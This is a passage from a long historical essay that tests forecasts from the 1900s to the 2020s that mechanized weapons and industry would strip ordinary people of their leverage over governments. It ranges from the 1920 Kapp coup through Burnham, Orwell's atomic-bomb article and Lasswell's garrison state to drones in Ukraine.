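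In March 1920, a brigade of right-wing volunteers, mostly veterans of the world war, occupied Berlin in an attempted coup, and the German government fled. Workers then called a general strike, and many officials refused to cooperate. The soldiers controlled the streets but could not make anyone run the trains or pay out money, and the coup collapsed within five days.

Blum was right that conscripts were harder to turn against a republic, and de Gaulle himself later benefited from this. In April 1961, when he was president, four retired generals seized Algiers with the help of professional paratroopers and the Foreign Legion. Conscripts heard de Gaulle's appeal for loyalty on their transistor radios, and many refused to follow the rebels. The rising was over within a week.

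Stalin also had reason to distrust tanks, because a few thousand well-armed men were a greater threat to him than millions of conscripts. The Soviet Union had four tank corps in 1938, more than any other country, but disbanded them in November 1939. The official reason was that large tank units had proved hard to control and vulnerable in Spain. Showalter (2014), in *On the Road to Modern War*, adds that Stalin saw them as a possible threat to himself.

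### The campaign of 1940

Hitler greatly expanded Seeckt's small army. In March 1935 he reintroduced conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions, which The Spectator expected to exceed 550,000 men. In 1936 the magazine reported that the infantry still used horses to pull its guns and supplies, and said the army had lost some of Seeckt's interest in surprise as it grew. It also mentioned the first armoured divisions and suggested that they might be formidable at the start of a war.

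When Germany attacked in the west in May 1940, France had 2,431 tanks and Germany had 2,439, by Doughty's count. The Germans put theirs into ten armoured divisions and massed most of those together. The French spread three armoured divisions, three mechanized divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies, and De Gaulle was still forming a fourth armoured division. German tanks broke through in the Ardennes and reached the Channel in ten days, and France signed an armistice after six weeks.

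The technical claim about tanks came true. A few thousand of them, used together and aimed at the enemy's rear, did roughly what Fuller, Liddell Hart and de Gaulle had predicted.

But Germany had about 157 divisions, so the ten armoured ones were about one in sixteen. Most of the others moved on foot. They pinned down the French along the rest of the front, followed the tanks to hold captured ground, and then occupied the country. The armoured divisions themselves included many conscripts, who operated their tanks well.

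Showalter points out that the breakthrough did not set the pattern for the rest of the war. By 1943 anti-tank defences had made such advances much harder against a competent enemy, and the winners relied on massive firepower and managing whole economies. He suggests that French planners, who had expected that kind of war, may have been ahead of their time. Debeney's joke about the S.O.S. was wrong about 1940 but fits the German invasion of the Soviet Union rather well. The armoured divisions won enormous victories in the summer of 1941 but were stuck outside Moscow by December. Germany had invaded with about three million men and more than 600,000 horses, and it needed many more men to replace its losses.

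### Mobilization by 1945

The *mobilization rate* is the size of a country's armed forces divided by its population. These are approximate figures for the main powers at or near their peak.

| Country | Date | Armed forces | Population | Mobilization rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1943 | 9.5 million | 80 million | 12% |
| Britain | 1945 | 5 million | 49 million | 10% |
| Japan | 1945 | 7 million | 72 million | 10% |
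| United States | 1945 | 12 million | 140 million | 9% |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 11 million | 170 million | 6% |

The Soviet rate looks low because the table leaves out the dead. About 34 million people served in the Soviet forces during the war. About 17 million served in Germany's, compared with 13 million in the First World War. The British Army alone had almost three million soldiers in 1945, while Fuller had expected 60,000 to be enough in 1946.

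The prediction that mechanized war would need fewer people did not come true in this period. Both sides could build tanks, so neither could rely on a small tank force to win quickly, and a long war used up men as well as machines. Tanks also needed fuel, spare parts, mechanics and lorry drivers. Britain began conscripting women in December 1941, and by 1944 more than half of its labour force was in the services or doing war work. Mass armies did not shrink until decades later.

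### What the bombers needed

Bombing turned out to take a great many people. A Lancaster, the main British heavy bomber of the later war years, carried seven men, and an American B-17 usually carried ten. About 125,000 aircrew served in Britain's Bomber Command, and more than 55,000 of them died. Mechanics, armourers, radar operators, cooks and clerks supported the crews. In 1944 the Royal Air Force had almost 1.2 million men and women, most of whom never flew on operations, and the US Army Air Forces had about 2.4 million. At the peak, another 1.7 million people in Britain and over two million in the United States worked in aircraft production.

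These air forces could not end the war alone in days, or even in years. German bombers dropped about 18,000 tons of high explosive on London in the main raids of 1940 and 1941, some sixty times what Liddell Hart counted for the whole First World War, and Britain kept fighting. The Allies dropped well over a million tons on Germany and killed at least 350,000 people there, but German arms production rose until the summer of 1944. The bombing then did great damage to fuel supplies and railways, but Germany surrendered only after Allied armies had overrun most of the country.

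Douhet had expected civilians to force their government to make peace. Most Britons did not want to surrender, and Germans who wanted to had no safe way to say so. He had also assumed that bombers would drop gas, but both sides held back from using it in Europe, largely because they feared retaliation.

Japan is the best case for Douhet, because it surrendered in August 1945 without an invasion of its main islands. By then American bombers had burned dozens of its cities and dropped two atomic bombs. But a naval blockade had also cut off most of Japan's supplies, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. Historians still disagree about which of these mattered most. Douhet's claim that bombers alone could decide a war did not come true in 1939–45, although bombing contributed a good deal to the Allied victory.

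### Leverage without freedom

The prediction that ordinary people would lose their leverage did not come true in the democracies. Workers in war industries were hard to replace, and some of them used this to bargain. About half a million American coal miners went on strike in 1943. Roosevelt's government took over the mines, but the miners won higher pay.

In the dictatorships, rulers needed nearly everyone and still gave them very little say. Hitler's government tried hard to prevent a repeat of the 1918 mutinies. It kept German rations up with food taken from occupied countries. By the summer of 1944 it also had more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war working in Germany, most of them under compulsion. And it punished disobedience brutally. German military authorities executed at least 15,000 of their own soldiers in the Second World War, compared with 48 in the First.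 There was no mass mutiny, and Germany kept fighting until the enemy was in Berlin.

So being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse together, before the government can punish them one by one. The German government needed its soldiers, but it could make each of them more afraid of disobeying than of fighting on.

Blum and Thorez had also predicted that a professional armoured corps would lead to aggression or repression in France. Nobody can test this directly, because France never created the corps. The Third Republic did fall in July 1940, but this followed a military defeat, when a frightened parliament voted full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain. As a soldier and war minister, Pétain had been one of the firmest defenders of the nation in arms.

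## 1901 to 1958: forecasts of rule by engineers and managers

De Gaulle wanted specialists in his tanks because he thought one-year conscripts could not master them. Other writers made a similar argument about factories, railways and power stations. They thought industry was becoming so technical that the few people who understood it would end up governing, and would support or manage everyone else.

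### Wells's people without a function

The English novelist H. G. Wells, in *Anticipations* (1901), tried to describe society around the year 2000. He wrote that peasants and labourers had done nearly all the physical work for forty centuries, which made them the lowest class but also "the most necessary of all". Machines were now taking over that work, and he expected four new classes to form. Shareholders would live on dividends without working for them. Engineers, mechanics, doctors and others with scientific training would do the useful work. Business managers, financiers, politicians and their clerks would live off the general confusion. The fourth class, at the bottom, would have neither property nor "any evident function in the social organism".

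Wells thought people fell into this bottom class when a machine replaced them or their industry moved away. Some still found work, but only until a machine could do it for less money. He expected the class to last as long as invention did, because every changing trade would leave some people behind. He had little sympathy for them. The economics website Econlib describes them as the greatest threat to humanity in Wells's scheme. He expected the new rulers to stop many of them from having children and to kill some.

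Wells expected war, rather than elections, to bring engineers to power. He thought political parties could hold their voters together only by patriotism, which depends on a foreign enemy, so democracies would drift into war. Party politicians would be hopeless at fighting a modern war. The technical men would then notice that they controlled the guns, the railways and the water supply, and would push the politicians aside, either gradually or by force.

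Wars did come, and governments relied heavily on scientists and engineers, but politicians still gave the orders. Wells also expected sheer numbers to matter less in war, and dismissed Russia as a breeding ground for illiterate peasants, but the Soviet Union's enormous army took Berlin in 1945. In Britain, war gave the unemployed a function again, with more than a million people out of work in 1939 and hardly any in 1943. Wells was right that machines would replace most unskilled manual labour by 2000, but most of the people they displaced, or their children, found other work.

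### Veblen's strike of engineers

The American economist Thorstein Veblen explained in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) how technical experts might take power without a war. He argued that mines, factories, power plants and railways now formed one interlocking system, so a stoppage in one part soon halted the others. In his view, the financiers who controlled the system did not understand it, and they made their money by holding back production to keep prices up, which he called sabotage. Engineers knew how to run the system at full capacity, but their employers did not want them to.

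The experts industry could not do without made up far less than one per cent of the population. Veblen thought that if they all stopped work together, production would soon collapse and the owners could not replace them. A council of these experts, which he called a "soviet of technicians", could then take over and plan production for use instead of profit.

Veblen doubted that this would happen, though readers have often taken it as a prediction. He called engineers "a harmless and docile sort", content with the living their employers gave them. Before they could act, they would have to survey the whole of industry, explain their plan to the public, and win almost unanimous support from the workers in transport and the main industries. They had done none of this, and he told the owners that they had nothing to worry about "just yet". Even in Veblen's plan, the experts needed the support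 of a great many ordinary workers to take over.

Stabile (1987), in *Veblen and the Political Economy of Technocracy*, points out that Veblen looked to workers to change society before he turned to engineers. In both cases he was reacting to a group that had become politically active, so his choice of engineers seems to have been more a response to current events than a conclusion drawn from technology.

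In the Soviet Union, expertise soon proved to be little protection. From 1928 Stalin's government was industrializing rapidly and was desperately short of engineers, but it arrested several thousand of them. In 1930 it put a group on trial for supposedly plotting to seize power. The other engineers did not strike. Despite the shortage, the police could arrest engineers one at a time while the colleges trained replacements.

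### Technocracy, 1932–33

Howard Scott turned some of Veblen's ideas into a movement. Temple (1944), a hostile socialist critic, traces the movement to 1919, when a few economists and technicians formed a group called the Technical Alliance. The group soon broke up, but in 1932 Scott was working with engineers at Columbia University on a survey of energy and employment in American industry. Newspapers discovered the survey that summer, when nearly a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and for a few months "Technocracy" was a national craze.

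Scott argued that industry was using more and more energy and less and less labour. Workers would therefore earn too little to buy what the machines produced, and the whole system of prices and wages would break down. He wanted to replace money with energy accounting. Engineers would measure all the energy that North America could use over a fixed period, subtract what it took to maintain industry and public services, and divide the rest equally:

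income per adult = (total energy − energy for industry and public services) ÷ number of adults

Each adult would receive this income as certificates. If making a coat took 50 units of energy, the coat would cost 50 units. The certificates would expire at the end of the period, and nobody could save, lend or give them away, so nobody could get rich or fall into debt. In the version that Scott's followers published in 1934, people would work about sixteen hours a week between the ages of 25 and 45.

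The plan also called for abolishing parties, parliament and elections. Experts would run each industry and promote their successors from within it, and the heads of the industries would choose a director for the whole continent. Scott thought that questions about production had technical answers, so there was nothing to vote on. But the energy needed to make something doesn't show how much people want it. If a hospital and a stadium needed the same energy, somebody would still have to decide which to build, and ordinary people could not remove whoever made that decision.

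The craze ended in January 1933. Reporters found that Scott had exaggerated his career as an engineer. He then gave a rambling speech to a New York dinner and a national radio audience, and within two weeks his Columbia colleagues had broken with him. In March Franklin Roosevelt became president and started large relief and public works programmes, which offered the unemployed more immediate help. Scott kept a smaller organization going for decades, but it never came close to governing.

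### Burnham's managers

James Burnham, an American philosopher who had just left the Trotskyist movement, thought Veblen had picked the wrong people. In *The Managerial Revolution*, Burnham (1941) argued that engineers were only highly skilled workers and that the next ruling class would be the managers, who bring together the materials, machines and workers. Wells, by contrast, had put business managers in his unproductive class.

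Burnham began with the skill that jobs required. A century earlier, he argued, it took years to train a good mechanic, but a worker could now learn a place on an assembly line in a couple of weeks. Meanwhile, a few jobs had become much harder. He concluded that workers could no longer take over the factories and run them, as they could have in Marx's time.

Owners had also stopped running their own companies. According to the biography *James Burnham*, Burnham drew on *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which he cited as evidence that managers with few shares controlled most large corporations. He expected governments to take over the main industries next. Managers would then control industry through the state, without needing to own property.

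Burnham made the same argument about weapons. Anyone could learn to fight as an infantryman, so rulers who armed the workers had risked revolution. Tanks and bombers took long training, and Burnham claimed that hardly any men in the air corps and other mechanized branches came from industrial work. This was soon out of date, because by 1945 the American and British forces had taught millions of conscripts and volunteers, many of them factory workers, to operate and repair such machines.

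Burnham thought parliaments were already losing power to government agencies, which could write detailed rules for industry. He expected dictatorship during the change to rule by managers, and probably a limited democracy later. He reasoned that the new rulers would need to know what people wanted, which is hard to find out when everyone is afraid to speak, and that elections would let discontented people "let off steam". But he thought state ownership of all the main industries would be a serious obstacle to democracy, because an opposition needs money and organizations that the government does not control.

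Unlike Veblen, Burnham often gave dates or named countries, so his predictions are unusually easy to score.

| Burnham's prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Germany will defeat Britain before it fights the Soviet Union | Did not come true: Germany invaded in June 1941 with Britain undefeated |
| The Soviet Union will split between Europe and Asia | Did not come true: it emerged from the war as a superpower |
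| Three super-states will form around the industries of the United States, Europe and Japan | Did not come true: there were two superpowers after 1945 |
| The American presidential election of 1940 may be the last regular one, or the next to last | Did not come true: the country has held one every four years since |
| Managers will rule through state ownership by about the mid-1960s | Partly true: communist states owned industry, but party leaders ruled the managers |

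In early 1941 Burnham also thought that parliamentary rule in England might not last the next few months. It survived, and in 1945 British voters replaced Winston Churchill's government with a Labour one, which nationalized coal, the railways and the Bank of England through acts of Parliament.

### Orwell's reply

In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), Orwell observed that Burnham kept "predicting a continuation of the thing that is happening". Burnham predicted a German victory when Germany was winning. He wrote of the Soviet Union breaking up when German troops were outside Moscow, and of a Soviet conquest of all Europe and Asia when Soviet troops were advancing. Orwell blamed this on power worship, which makes whoever is winning look invincible and makes change look faster and more complete than it is.

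Orwell admitted that these mistakes did not disprove the theory. He thought it explained the Soviet Union better than any other, and he agreed that the world had been drifting towards rule by small groups for fifty years. He too was extending a trend when he called capitalism "obviously doomed". He predicted that the Soviet government would either become democratic or perish. It collapsed in 1991, but he had set no deadline.

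Orwell argued more convincingly that dictatorships fail because rulers are most likely to make huge mistakes where public opinion has no power. His example was Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union while Germany was still at war with Britain and the United States was preparing to fight. One war is weak evidence for this, since Stalin also ignored public opinion and won. But Burnham had similarly written that dictators cannot learn what their people think. If both men were right, rulers need honest criticism from ordinary people as well as their work, and factory machines don't supply that criticism.

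Orwell also accused Burnham of ignoring what machines had done for equality. Civilization had once needed most people to do exhausting work so that a few could be free of it, Orwell argued, but machines had ended that need. His argument answers the claim that inequality is inevitable but not the worry about workers' leverage, because a machine that spares a labourer from drudgery also lets his employer manage without him.

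### Two warnings in fiction

Kurt Vonnegut and Michael Young wanted readers to dislike the similar societies they described, so it would be unfair to score their books as forecasts. Vonnegut had worked in public relations for General Electric. In his novel *Player Piano* (1952), engineers and managers run automated factories, and most other men must choose between the army and a corps that does pointless public works. These men have food and televisions but feel useless. They revolt and smash the machines, and then some of the rebels start repairing the machines for fun.

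Michael Young, a sociologist who had helped to write Labour's 1945 manifesto, narrated *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) through a complacent historian writing in 2034. In the Britain he describes, tests identify every clever child, who is then trained for the elite. The working class loses leverage because its potential leaders join that elite. Ernest Bevin left school at eleven, built Britain's biggest trade union and became foreign secretary. In Young's Britain, he would have gone to university and ended up negotiating for employers.

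### Where experts gained power

Burnham was right that government agencies would grow. They now write far more rules than legislatures do, on subjects from share trading to drug safety, and central bankers in most rich democracies set interest rates without asking voters. In large companies, salaried managers made most of the decisions. Global Policy Journal's *James Burnham's managerialism eighty years later* describes how the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the sociologist Raymond Aron took up similar ideas in the 1960s, when many people thought American and Soviet industry were becoming alike.

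But others set the terms on which these experts held power. A 1946 American law required agencies to publish most proposed rules and hear objections, and it let courts strike the rules down. In 1947 Congress overrode President Truman's veto to rewrite the labour law enforced by one of the agencies Burnham had named. Shareholders kept the right to dismiss managers, and in the 1980s investors bought many companies and dismissed their managers.

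Engineers came closest to ruling in communist countries. In 2002 all nine members of the Chinese Communist Party's top committee had trained as engineers. They had risen through the party and governed as its leaders.

### Why the engineers never took over

Engineers worked for rival companies, disagreed about politics as much as other people did, and had little reason to act together. The ambitious ones hoped to become managers. Knowing how to run a power station also doesn't give anyone command of the police. American voters elected Herbert Hoover, a successful mining engineer, as president in 1928, but voted him out in 1932, at the height of the Technocracy craze.

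Ordinary people were also becoming more powerful, which none of these forecasters had expected. Britain's electorate grew from under seven million in 1900 to almost 29 million in 1929, partly because politicians found it hard to refuse the vote to men who had fought in the First World War. British trade unions had about two million members in 1901 and more than nine million in 1950. American unions grew from about three million members in 1933 to about 17 million in the mid-1950s.

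Veblen's interlocking system helped the unions because ordinary workers could stop it, as engineers could. At the end of 1936, workers sat down inside General Motors factories in Flint, Michigan, and refused to leave. They held plants that made car bodies and later one that made all of Chevrolet's engines, so a few thousand people brought most of the company to a halt. Many did jobs of the kind that Burnham said anyone could learn in a couple of weeks, but the company could not train replacements while the strikers occupied its factories. Michigan's governor, whom union members had helped to elect that November, sent troops to keep order but would not use them to clear the factories. General Motors recognized the union after six weeks.

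Industry did become more technical in these decades, but the prediction that ordinary people would no longer be needed did not come true. American manufacturing employed about nine million people in 1939 and more than fifteen million in 1957. Employers needed less skill from many workers but still needed them in large numbers, and those workers could vote and strike. In the democracies, contrary to the predictions, ordinary people had not lost their leverage by 1958 and elected government had not ended.

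## The 1940s: Orwell on the atomic bomb and Lasswell on the garrison state

Burnham thought tanks and bombers weakened ordinary men because few could learn to use them. Orwell worried more about who could afford to build them. Ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he argued in a short newspaper article that the atomic bomb might make revolt impossible. Four years earlier, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell had predicted that fear of bombers would bring soldiers to power.

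### Orwell's argument

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), Orwell thought the most urgent question about the bomb was how hard it was to make. According to earlier rumours, almost anybody would be able to build one once physicists had split the atom. If that had been true, he wrote, small states would have become the equals of great ones and governments would have lost much of their power over individuals. But President Truman's remarks suggested that the bomb required an enormous industrial effort, which only three or four countries could manage.

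Orwell then proposed that, with some exceptions, an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

Orwell's main evidence was the musket. It could be made almost anywhere, and he thought it had made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could make it, and smugglers could get it to Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans. He argued that every later military invention had favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over the rest. He counted five states able to fight a major war in 1939 and only three in 1945.

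Orwell expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb within a few years. The great powers might then tacitly agree never to use it on each other, and threaten only people who could not retaliate. Since they could not conquer one another, they would probably keep ruling the world between them in a permanent "cold war". The bomb might also rob "the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt". He thought only slow changes in population could upset this arrangement, which might be as stable as the slave empires of antiquity.

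He hedged most of this with "may" and "likely", so these scores apply to what he thought most probable.

| Orwell's prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union will have the bomb within a few years | Came true: it tested one in August 1949 |
| The great powers will not use the bomb on each other | Came true so far: nobody has used one in war since 1945 |
| Only three or four countries will be able to make it | Did not come true: nine countries now have nuclear weapons |
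| Two or three super-states, each under an oligarchy, will divide the world | Partly true: there were two rival blocs, but the United States and most of its richer allies had elected governments |
| Subject peoples will have even less hope | Did not come true in the colonies; partly true in Eastern Europe until 1989 |
| Oppressed classes will lose all power to revolt | Did not come true |
| Only slow changes in population can upset the balance | Did not come true: the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 |

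Orwell's prediction of a nuclear stalemate was impressive for 1945, when many people expected either world government or the end of civilization. Luck may have helped it come true, since the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

Orwell was wrong about who could build the bomb. Pakistan and North Korea are poor, and both have built it. Germany and Japan could easily afford nuclear weapons but rely on American protection and have signed a treaty against acquiring them. So politics as well as cost has kept the number of nuclear states low.

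The bomb did little to help colonial powers keep their colonies. France tested its first one in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and left Algeria two years later. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, though the enemies they fought had no nuclear weapons. Orwell was closer to the truth about Eastern Europe. When Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian rising of 1956, the United States stayed out, largely because intervening might have started a nuclear war.

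### Why the bomb is useless against one's own cities

A ruler who drops an atomic bomb on a rebellious city destroys the factories and kills the taxpayers he wants to control, along with his supporters there. If the city is his capital, the crowd is probably near his ministries. The rebels know this, so they have little reason to believe a threat to do it.

South Africa's white government built six atomic bombs while it was fighting a long revolt in the black townships. It found no use for them against the revolt, dismantled them around 1990, and handed over power after an election in 1994. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow briefly controlled one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. The coup failed in three days because they could not get soldiers to storm a parliament building surrounded by a crowd.

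Governments sometimes wreck their own cities, as the Syrian government did in Hama in 1982 and in Aleppo between 2012 and 2016. But it used artillery and aircraft, one district at a time, and still needed ground forces to take the ruins. Orwell seems to have assumed that a weapon that could frighten a foreign government could also frighten a crowd.

### Testing the rule

Orwell's rule could still be right even if he misapplied it to the bomb. The historian James (2023) makes a similar case about mass armies. He argues that war became democratic after the French Revolution, that politics then did too, and that power is now moving away from the people again as technology takes over the fighting.

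However, cheap weapons existed long before democracy. A sceptic replying to the 2026 forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, and asks where the democracy was. The economics writer Noah Smith says in *The future of war is the future of society* (Noahpinion, 2025) that gunpowder armies grew from tens of thousands of men to hundreds of thousands in the 1600s, and that the countries that won tended to be the best at collecting taxes. One of the most successful was Louis XIV's France, an absolute monarchy whose infantry carried muskets.

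Expensive weapons have also favored despotism less than Orwell thought. Battleships were among the costliest things a state could buy, yet sailors from the German battle fleet began the revolution of 1918. Another of the forum's commenters mentions the trireme, the warship on which Athens built its naval empire. Each trireme took about 170 skilled rowers, mostly from the middle and lower classes, and Athens may have become democratic partly because it needed them. Since 1945, weapons have become more expensive than ever, yet far more countries have become democracies.

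These cases suggest that Orwell combined two different things, a weapon's price and the number of people needed to operate it. A cheap weapon gives people a chance in a revolt because they can get hold of it. A weapon that takes many people to operate gives them leverage because they can refuse to operate it, even if it is as expensive as a battleship, which needs a crew of a thousand. But a weapon could also be cheap and need hardly anyone, and Orwell's rule is wrong about such a weapon if a government can buy thousands of them.

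Even the rifle did not always help rebels. Engels thought better rifles had made street uprisings nearly hopeless, while Orwell thought they gave weak nations a chance of independence. Both were probably right, because an army fighting in city streets had more rifles than the rebels and could bring up artillery, but a few men with rifles in the mountains could ambush a column and disappear.

### Cheap rifles and rockets since 1945

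The trend towards weapons that only great powers could use effectively, which Orwell thought the bomb would complete, partly reversed within a generation. Two years after his article, Soviet designers completed the AK-47, a rifle that was cheap, hard to break and easy to use. Factories in many countries have since made tens of millions of AK-type rifles. From 1961 the Soviet Union produced the RPG-7, a shoulder-fired rocket launcher that lets one man disable an armoured vehicle. Chechen fighters used such launchers to destroy much of a Russian armoured brigade in Grozny at the start of 1995.

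This helped the weak fight, and guerrillas with such weapons won several of the wars of decolonization. It did much less for freedom. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the Taliban in Afghanistan won power with cheap weapons and then ruled as dictators. Many of these movements also depended on the Soviet Union or China for weapons, so the governments that made the weapons could decide which rebels to arm.

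### Whether small drones favour the many or the few

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, small drones have provided a new test. The most common kind is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies into its target. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year.

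In *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* (2026), the economist Brad DeLong republished an essay by Smith that explains why armies want so many drones. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Smith that an FPV drone costs about $400 or $500, an artillery shell about $4,000 and a modern tank perhaps $5 million. He said a laser for shooting drones down costs about as much as 6,000 of them. Azhnyuk has an interest in these comparisons because he sells drone technology, but the drone would be very cheap even if his figures were off by a factor of several. Smith cites an estimate that drones now cause about 96 percent of Russian casualties.

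Some writers conclude that drones favour the weak. Tugendhat, in *The New Equalisers*, compares them with Samuel Colt's revolver, which let anyone win a fight regardless of strength or training. Pemberton, in *Cheap drones have made modern wars unwinnable*, argues that a weapon you can launch from a flatbed truck helps whoever is holding ground. His evidence includes the 2026 war with Iran, in which the United States used weapons that cost a thousand times as much as the drones they shot down, spent about $35 billion, and reached only a stalemate.

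Drone warfare in Ukraine also involves many people. Mead (2026) met drone operators in their twenties who had learned their skills from video games, and elderly volunteers weaving camouflage nets. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) argue that anyone who wants to learn from Ukraine should study the people behind the drones before the drones. A commenter on the forum thinks skilled pilots could become like the citizen infantry of ancient Athens, a class large enough to need the vote and organized enough to demand it.

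Others think drones will favour the few, mainly because they expect drones to stop needing pilots. Kingston (2025) argues that if people no longer fight wars or make the weapons, power will pass to whoever owns the machines, factories and data. Workers could no longer stop production by striking. He wants Britain to teach its citizens to build and control drones, so that the skill at least spreads widely. Smith points out that China makes nearly all the batteries and electric motors that drones need. Azhnyuk thinks China could produce four billion FPV drones, a thousand times Ukraine's output.

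Both sides can cite the newest drones as evidence. Azhnyuk says that learning to fly an older FPV drone took a couple of months, whereas a soldier with a new one can mark the target area on a smartphone and let the drone find the enemy. That makes the weapon easier for a rebel to use, but it also means that a government needs fewer trained people who might refuse to fly it.

Most of the evidence concerns small states fighting large ones, which Orwell treated as the same question as citizens fighting their own government. Ukraine is a state with a large army, taxes and foreign aid, so its success with drones doesn't show that citizens could use them against their rulers. Reason's *Ukraine's Drones Just Took Down a Chunk of Russia's Bomber Fleet* (2025) reports that Iran passed its cheap Shahed drones to the Houthis in Yemen and to militias in Iraq, but also that Azerbaijan used Israeli drones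 to crush Armenian separatists in 2020.

Myanmar is a closer test. Rebels there used modified commercial drones to help overrun army bases in late 2023. The army then bought drones and jamming equipment, much of it Chinese, and had retaken several towns by 2025. The cheap weapon gave the rebels an advantage only until the government had it too. Orwell had allowed for this when he wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak "so long as there is no answer to it". It is still unclear whether drones will favour citizens or their governments.

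### Lasswell's garrison state

Orwell feared that governments with terrible weapons would no longer have to worry about their people. Lasswell (1941), in *The Garrison State*, expected governments to worry about their people constantly but still give them no say. A garrison state is a society in which specialists in violence are the most powerful group. Lasswell thought the world might be moving towards this kind of society and away from rule by businessmen, whom he called specialists in bargaining.

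Lasswell based his idea of the garrison state mainly on air war. In earlier wars, soldiers took the risks while most civilians stayed safe. Bombers put everyone in danger, which Lasswell called the "socialization of danger". He thought that if this danger became permanent, a government would have to treat the whole nation as a single military enterprise and judge every factory, school and newspaper by what it added to fighting strength. Military officers would then run the whole society and would have to learn to manage industry and public opinion.

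These rulers would need willing workers, because anyone can "throw sand in the gears" of an assembly line. They would therefore reduce differences in income, give everyone a job and a duty to do it, and use propaganda and war scares to keep people obedient. Plebiscites in which people could only show unanimous support would replace parties, legislatures and real elections.

Lasswell thought unskilled workers would become dispensable. Machines were reducing the need for their labour in war and production, so he expected the rulers to treat them with less consideration and put many of them into forced labour. He thought the rulers might eventually use drugs to stop people from thinking critically.

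Lasswell called his picture of the garrison state "no dogmatic forecast" and offered it as one probable future among several, to help researchers decide what was urgent to study. That makes it hard to refute, but he did name Japan, Germany, Russia and the United States as places where a garrison state might appear.

Japan and Germany became democracies after losing the war. The Soviet Union had most of the features Lasswell described, except that party leaders controlled the soldiers. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev dismissed Marshal Zhukov, his defence minister and the country's most famous general, without much trouble. North Korea probably comes closest today, with a huge army and a permanent war scare, but a family and its party rule there. The United States is the most important test, because after 1949 it faced an enemy with atomic bombs for forty years.

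### Why the United States did not become one

Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, accepts that the danger was real. He argues that the Cold War pushed the United States towards a much stronger central government, but that American hostility to strong government worked against this. The constitution divided power between president and Congress, so either could block a large new programme. Many officials, including some of the most senior, also sincerely believed that government should be limited.

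Friedberg examines how the government obtained money, soldiers, weapons, research and industrial capacity between 1945 and about 1961. In each area, serious proposals would have demanded more from citizens and given Washington more control, and he asks why they failed. The Claremont Review of Books lists some of these proposals, including central planning of industry and making weapons in public factories. The government instead bought most of its weapons from private companies. According to *Fortress America*, a Washington Examiner review of Friedberg's book, military spending mostly stayed below 10 percent of national output in the 1950s and 1960s. The army drafted 6 percent of eligible young men in 1953, but less than 0.5 percent by 1960.

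The main rival explanation is the bomb. Friedberg quotes the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who argued that nuclear weapons let the United States build the world's most formidable military force "even with a weak government". On this view, Americans avoided the garrison state because their government could threaten the Soviet Union without conscripting and taxing them as heavily as it had in 1944.

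Friedberg replies that the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still built an enormous army and a command economy, so the technology did not dictate the choice. This is a good argument against the view that the bomb alone explains the American outcome. But without the bomb, the United States would have needed far more soldiers to defend Western Europe, and the cost might have overcome its dislike of strong government. The bomb probably made restraint practical, and American politics then favoured it. If so, a very expensive weapon reduced the American government's need for soldiers and the country stayed democratic, which is the opposite of what Orwell's rule predicts.

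There is some evidence that warnings like Lasswell's may also have helped to prevent what he described. Grossman (2002), in *The Early Cold War and American Political Development*, reviews the historian Michael Hogan's work on the Truman administration, whose senior officials debated whether they were creating a garrison state. In his farewell address of January 1961, President Eisenhower warned against the "unwarranted influence" of the military and the arms industry. It is harder to show that Lasswell's article influenced Truman's officials or Eisenhower, because Americans had distrusted standing armies since the eighteenth century.

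### The evidence against Friedberg

Grossman thinks the government became much stronger than Friedberg allows. Between 1947 and 1953 it set up security agencies with wide discretion and little political supervision, and gave the president more power. The FBI and CIA often treated dissent at home as part of the foreign threat. The civil defence agency ran a long propaganda campaign to train Americans to control their fear of nuclear war. Grossman calls the result a "civic garrison", which was far from a police state but restricted civil liberties in the name of security.

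The strongest evidence for this is a Senate inquiry's report, the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). It found that the FBI carried out 740,000 investigations of "subversive matters" between 1955 and 1975, and 190,000 of "extremist matters". Its targets included the women's liberation movement, church groups opposed to the Vietnam War and the non-violent civil rights movement. Friedberg's figures on taxes, conscription and arms contracts can't capture this surveillance because it cost little and most people never noticed it, so a government could demand less of its citizens by those measures while still spying on them.

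Yet the Senate investigated the FBI and published what it found, which no garrison state would have allowed. Lasswell's prediction that legislatures and elections would disappear did not come true in the United States. The weaker claim that permanent danger makes a country less free is partly true.

The United States has recently made more use of soldiers at home. The Nation (2025) reported that by October 2025 President Trump had deployed roughly 35,000 federal troops inside the country, largely to support immigration enforcement. A photograph in Just Security's *National Guard* shows National Guard troops still patrolling Washington in March 2026. These deployments don't fit Lasswell's theory well, because an elected civilian ordered them and he cited immigration and crime, not a threat of air attack.

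## 1951 to today: whether modern dictatorships became immune to revolt

Lasswell expected the rulers of a garrison state to keep people obedient with jobs, propaganda and fear. After the Second World War, a government with tanks, a large secret police and control of every radio station seemed to have little to fear from its own people. The best-known version of this idea is the *totalitarian model*, the Cold War theory that one-party regimes with modern means of control were a new type of government that no internal revolt could overthrow.

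Some of the writers who thought revolt had become hopeless blamed technology. Others thought the party and its ideology mattered more, and these writers could be right even if tanks and radios made little difference.

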